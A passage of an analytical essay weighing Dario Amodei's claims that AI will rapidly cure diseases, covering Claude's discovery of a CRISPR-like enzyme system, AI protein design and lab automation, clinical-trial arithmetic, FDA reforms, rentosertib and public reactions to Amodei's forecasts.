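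His observation that the same people keep making discoveries is also hard to interpret, because success brings money. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost the same scores, but the winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years. Early luck can therefore bring later resources, though the study doesn't show that those resources produce discoveries. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that among American scientists close to the cut-off for a grant, those who narrowly missed and stayed in research went on to write highly cited papers more often than the narrow winners. This favours Amodei, because it suggests that money may matter less than it seems,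 though neither study measured discoveries as rare as CRISPR.

### The enzyme search of September 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic set up a biology group to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries like CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) links that aim directly to Amodei's essay. The group's first result came from agents, which are copies of an AI model (here, Anthropic's Claude) that carry out a task on their own.

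Constantin (2026) describes the method in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The team gave Claude one instruction, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents added new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

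The discovery came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Its layout resembles CRISPR's.

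Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). They found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. But they had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs, and nobody knew the system's function. ART research is therefore only slightly further along than CRISPR research was in 1987. The time it takes to find ART's function will be a better test of Amodei's argument than the 21 hours were, because finding it requires experiments.

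Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied the same enzymes for his doctorate in Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was first. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarizes what he told CNN. He says that his unpublished work describes the same patterns, and that he had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of them on a private Claude account. He calls the result "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove that it had. He thinks a likelier explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, The New York Times reported in September.

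Outsiders can't settle this while Mestre's work remains unpublished. If he is right, Claude was not the first to notice the pattern, but it may still have found it independently, much as three groups reached the same conclusion about CRISPR in 2005. An independent finding would be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence that biology is full of discoveries that humans overlook, because a human had already noticed this one. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin gave the agents less credit, saying that they excel at "grunt work" when specialists direct them. He pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

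### Designing proteins

The clearest results come from protein design, where a laboratory can check an AI's designs within weeks. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins to stick to 15 target proteins. Many drugs work this way. The models chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran specialized, publicly available design programs, and picked the best candidates. People gave the models a long opening prompt and a large computing budget, but no scientific guidance after that.

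Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 of them (27%) bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. One of these was TNFα, an inflammatory protein that several expert groups had struggled with. Only the less capable of the two models succeeded against it, and Anthropic doesn't know why. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, maltose-binding protein, was confirmed to bind; the protein has little for a binder to attach to.

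Faster design speeds up the whole cycle much less than it speeds up the design step. Suppose a specialist needs six weeks to design a set of proteins and a laboratory needs four weeks to test them. If AI does the design in two days, that step goes 21 times as fast, but the cycle only shrinks from ten weeks to a little over four. The four weeks of testing are much harder to shorten. The computing is already getting cheaper. Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target in Anthropic's test, and Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal model then took under four weeks to make more than 30 biology programs run about four times as fast.

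A protein that binds is also only the first step towards a drug, as Anthropic acknowledges. Mahajan thinks drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, and that the high cost comes from testing them. On that view, better protein design mainly adds to a supply of ideas that companies already have.

### AI that revises its own experiments

Learning from a failed experiment and trying again is central to Amodei's idea of a virtual biologist, but Anthropic's protein test did not require Claude to do this. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio tested this ability in GPT-5 in December 2025, using DNA cloning, the process McCarty complains about. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose more changes. The best version produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA, though scientists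 still had to wait for the bacteria to grow.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks replaced most of the manual lab work with robots. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures for making a protein, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to adjust the next round. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The reactions used cell extracts instead of living cells, one of the remedies McCarty recommends, so nobody had to wait for cells to grow. Both projects suited AI well because each had a single number to improve and gave results quickly, two advantages that Rodriques's gasket problem lacked.

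AI's work on smaller tasks is uneven. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that experts rated cloning instructions from Biomni, an AI agent for biologists, at about 4.5 out of 5, about the same as instructions from human experts. When Claude analysed a chemical sample for Anthropic's August study, it suggested the same follow-up test that the laboratory had independently run. But Anthropic reported in a post on agents in biology that several agents, including Claude, could not fetch virus sequences from a public database accurately enough to build reliable datasets. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when researchers gave them a dedicated retrieval tool.

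By late 2026, AI had done several parts of a virtual biologist's job. It had chosen what to look for in a huge database, designed molecules that worked, and improved laboratory procedures over repeated rounds. None of these projects shows AI inventing a new way of measuring cells. Such an invention would matter more to Amodei's argument, because he credits tools of this kind with much of biology's progress. AI also did not manage a whole research programme, which would include dealing with broken equipment and ambiguous results.

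AI had also met part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. According to Anthropic's August study, AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Agents could also search the internet, write software and direct laboratory robots. But the definition also requires AI to outperform Nobel Prize winners in biology as well as in mathematics, and to work alone for weeks. The longest session in Anthropic's enzyme and protein projects lasted 48 hours.

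## Clinical trials and the promise of cures in 2026

A protein that AI designs in a day still has to go through human trials before doctors can prescribe it. Companies usually run a small Phase I trial to check safety and find a dose, a Phase II trial to look for early signs of benefit, and a large Phase III trial to confirm them. Amodei suggested in 2024 that a very effective drug could get through these trials in about a year. The figure came up again in his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

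Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), quotes Amodei as telling Patel that trials "will take one year". But in the transcript it is Patel who says "suppose it takes a year", while making a point about how much computing power Anthropic should buy. Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The mistake hardly affects Teslo's argument, since Amodei's 2024 essay contains the same figure.

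### Better drugs and faster trials

Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to speed up clinical trials, thinks Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI could improve those odds by designing better ones. But a better drug would not speed up the work of running the trial, in which a company has to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfy unclear regulations and ship refrigerated vials across the country.

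She also doubts that the odds will improve much without more trials. Drug-design systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses poorly. Human data come from trials, especially small early ones, where researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. AI therefore needs results from trials to design the drugs that are supposed to make later trials easy.

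Her best evidence is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it in rats by removing their ovaries, and a drug that works in those rats usually works in people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. The difficulty is that the trials' endpoint, the outcome they measure, is broken bones, which are infrequent and unpredictable even in people at high risk. A Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

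These figures support Teslo on the odds of success. With 83.7% of trials succeeding, companies spend roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion on Phase III for each drug that passes. Even an AI that picked only drugs that pass would reduce that spending by about a sixth.

But Amodei's argument depends more on effect size, or how large a difference a drug makes, which Teslo's distinction leaves out. Imagine that 1 in 100 untreated people breaks a bone each year, and that a new drug prevents every fracture. Researchers give the drug to half of their volunteers. If the drug did nothing, each fracture would be equally likely in either half, and the chance of the first six all occurring in the untreated half would be 1 in 64. By the usual standards, that result would be good evidence that the drug works. Among 600 untreated people, about six would be expected to break a bone in a year, and the trial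 needs another 600 on the drug. But the untreated group would reach six fractures only slightly more than half the time, so a careful company would enrol about 1,900 people in all.

Weaker drugs need far larger trials. The table assumes the same fracture rate and a 90% chance of a clear result. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

| Fractures prevented | Person-years needed |
|---|---|
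| 25% | about 58,000 |
| 50% | about 12,000 |
| 100% | about 1,900 |

The trials Teslo describes come to between 30,000 and 80,000 person-years, which is about the size needed to test a drug that prevents a quarter of fractures. A near-perfect drug would need fewer, so Amodei is correct that a trial could show it works in a year, even for osteoporosis. Teslo concedes in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she doesn't think this solves the general problem.

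One reader who replied to her on the Asimov Press website went further, arguing that nobody would need 15 years of follow-up if every patient with a chronic disease were healthy a few months after taking a drug. This is persuasive for people who are already ill, but less so for prevention, where patients feel well to begin with and researchers have to wait to see whether they develop strokes or dementia.

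Small, quick trials also miss harm. Suppose the perfect bone drug caused a rare kind of liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 users each year. A one-year trial with 950 people on the drug would have about a 39% chance of including no cases. Merck had a related problem with odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug that prevented about half of spine fractures. It worked so well that Merck decided in 2012 to end its trial of 16,000 women early. Longer follow-up then showed that the drug raised the risk of stroke, which a larger effect on bones would not have revealed any sooner. Merck abandoned the drug in 2016.

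Trial length matters so much to Amodei's forecast because researchers often need several attempts. At seven to eight years per drug, a decade has room for only one attempt, and researchers would learn from a failure too late to use the lessons in that decade. If trials took a year and the laboratory work between them took another, a decade would have room for five. Companies can also test many drugs at once. Ten independent drugs with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success, but researchers would have to design all ten using only what they knew at the start.

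### What regulators could change

Amodei and Teslo both want regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. These endpoints can affect which diseases attract money as well as how long trials take. Teslo cites a comparison of blood cancers and solid tumours by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money.

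For osteoporosis, the obvious surrogate is bone density. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get the FDA to accept it, a delay Teslo blames on scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process. More intelligence would not have directly fixed any of these problems. The FDA accepted hip bone density in December 2025, so companies can now measure its change over two years instead of waiting for fractures in thousands of people.

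Surrogates can mislead, however. *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis* (Riggs et al., 1990) found that fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35% but did not significantly reduce spine fractures. Women who took it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere. When a reader raised the general worry about bad surrogates, Teslo answered that she would accept some drugs that don't work very well if patients got more drugs overall.

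In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI will "jam or overload" the approval system unless regulators reform it. He wants them to decide now what evidence would persuade them to let AI replace some experiments. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is toxic and what dose to test. Trials might also use "synthetic control arms", which replace some of the placebo group with data on other patients. He wants faster approval for drugs that work strikingly well, without letting in "snake-oil drugs".

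Teslo would start with Phase I. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan first. People in the industry told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast. Her remedy would produce more human data for AI to learn from, whereas several of Amodei's would reduce the need for new data. Hers looks safer to adopt today because it doesn't require anyone to trust a prediction. But it would do little directly for the long Phase III trials that she says deter investors.

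The FDA had already started on some of this. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out many animal tests for antibody drugs, partly by using computer models of toxicity. In June it created a voucher that cuts its final review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. In November its leaders described a way to approve treatments made for one or a few patients, such as KJ Muldoon's gene edit. In February 2026 they said the default requirement for approval would be one large trial plus supporting evidence, rather than two large trials.

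Most of these changes don't shorten the wait inside a trial. The voucher saves less than a year out of seven or eight. Dropping the second Phase III trial may save more money than time, because companies often run the two at once. The bone density decision does shorten the wait, but it covers one disease and took more than a decade.

### Rentosertib, a drug from generative AI

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that rentosertib blocks and to design the drug. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills people within five years of diagnosis. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug, which usually takes several years.

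Xu and colleagues (2025) report the Phase II trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98 ml, while the 17 on placebo lost 20 ml.

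That is a promising result for a disease in which lung capacity normally falls. But the groups were so small that, by a rough calculation from the published ranges, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 ml in the placebo's favour to 250 ml in the drug's favour. A larger and longer trial is needed to narrow that range.

Insilico announced that the first Phase III patient had received a dose of rentosertib on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which means late 2029 or 2030. People first took the drug in late 2021, so human testing and review would take eight or nine years, slightly longer than the seven to eight years Amodei calls typical. Even if AI had discovered the drug instantly, patients would receive it only about 18 months earlier.

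Rentosertib shows that faster discovery alone leaves most of a drug's development schedule unchanged. It doesn't refute Amodei's argument, because Insilico designed it with much weaker AI than he has in mind, and it doesn't work nearly well enough to end a trial early.

### "Relics of the past"

In an August 2026 post on X, quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said that most people think it deceptive. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Amodei wrote the post weeks before Anthropic's expected share listing.

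Amodei's proposed solution was to actually cure cancer. In *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) doubted that even this would win people over, because she thought they mainly feared that AI would take away their agency and purpose.

On November 10, Anthropic released a video to market its shares. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). He also said that "if we do this right" humanity could enter "an age of miracles".

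This goes well beyond the 2024 essay, in which Amodei predicted only better treatment for heart disease and made exceptions for rare cancers and existing Alzheimer's damage. The essay's 5 to 10 years also start only when powerful AI arrives. In February he told Patel there was about an even chance it would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three. Adding 5 to 10 years gives a range of 2032 to 2039, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 excludes the last few years of that range.

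The essay also contains a good argument against the video. Amodei wrote that he was often turned off by AI leaders who sounded like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting your own investments. A chief executive promising miracles in a video that sells his company's shares is a clear example of that.

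Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and other major diseases. They said their AI can already cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. This is useful, but it doesn't shorten the years that patients spend in the trial.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces many other reactions from X. The cardiologist Eric Topol also said "impossible", but described himself as very optimistic about AI's effect on health. The virologist Angela Rasmussen joked about testing for every disease with one drop of blood, a reference to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. The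 joke is unfair in one respect, because Theranos lied about an existing machine, while Amodei made a forecast.

Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, expects "steady and incremental" progress. He wrote that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and that randomized trials in people are the slowest part of the process. Current drug development timelines support his view. If drugs keep taking seven to eight years to get through trials and review, the ones that end these diseases by late 2036 would have to enter trials by about 2029. After approval, companies would still have to make enough for hundreds of millions of people.

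Some drug developers sympathized with the direction of Amodei's predictions but not with his deadline. Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an "AI bull", expects timelines to get much shorter but says developers aren't allowed to skip animal tests, manufacturing or trials. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, thinks it is realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. That would be an enormous achievement, but it would not eliminate cancer.

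Existing drugs give more support to Amodei's optimism. Trefethen and Dattani tell the story of xanomeline on their podcast *Hard Drugs*. Researchers tested it against Alzheimer's in the 1990s and noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but they shelved it because it caused vomiting and stomach pain. Others later paired it with trospium, which blocks its effects outside the brain, and the combination was approved for schizophrenia in 2024. A smart enough reader of the early results might have suggested the pairing decades sooner. Trefethen hopes AI will find more such uses for old drugs, many of which are cheap to make and have known side effects. Companies would still have to test each new use.

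*Must AI cure cancer?*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, argues that curing cancer quickly is too demanding a test of AI. The cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years for decades, and an AI that only reversed this trend would still do a great deal of good.

### Emma Pierson's case for waiting

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Singh (2026) reports in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that before the opening bell, Amodei told the audience about his father, whose treatment came too late. Amodei sees the story as a reason to hurry.

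Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a similar reason to want faster progress but came to the opposite conclusion. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay for *The Atlantic* in June, Pierson (2026) writes that she carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer to one in four by age 40. Her mother has the same mutation and developed the disease at 45. Pierson nevertheless found herself hoping that GPT-6 would disappoint.

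One reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. She says most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. If she is right, slowing AI would do patients little harm in the near term. She also thinks society needs time to prepare for what AI may do to jobs, inequality, surveillance and war, and she would accept a later cure to allow for that.

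The harm from delaying AI depends on who is right about the cure. If AI could prevent 95% of America's roughly 626,000 cancer deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about 595,000 preventable deaths there alone. Pierson can accept that risk for herself, but she would also be accepting it for patients who might choose differently. If she is right that a cure is far off, the harm from a pause now is much smaller and harder to estimate. A government could also slow AI while speeding up trials, so that patients got the drugs researchers have already found.
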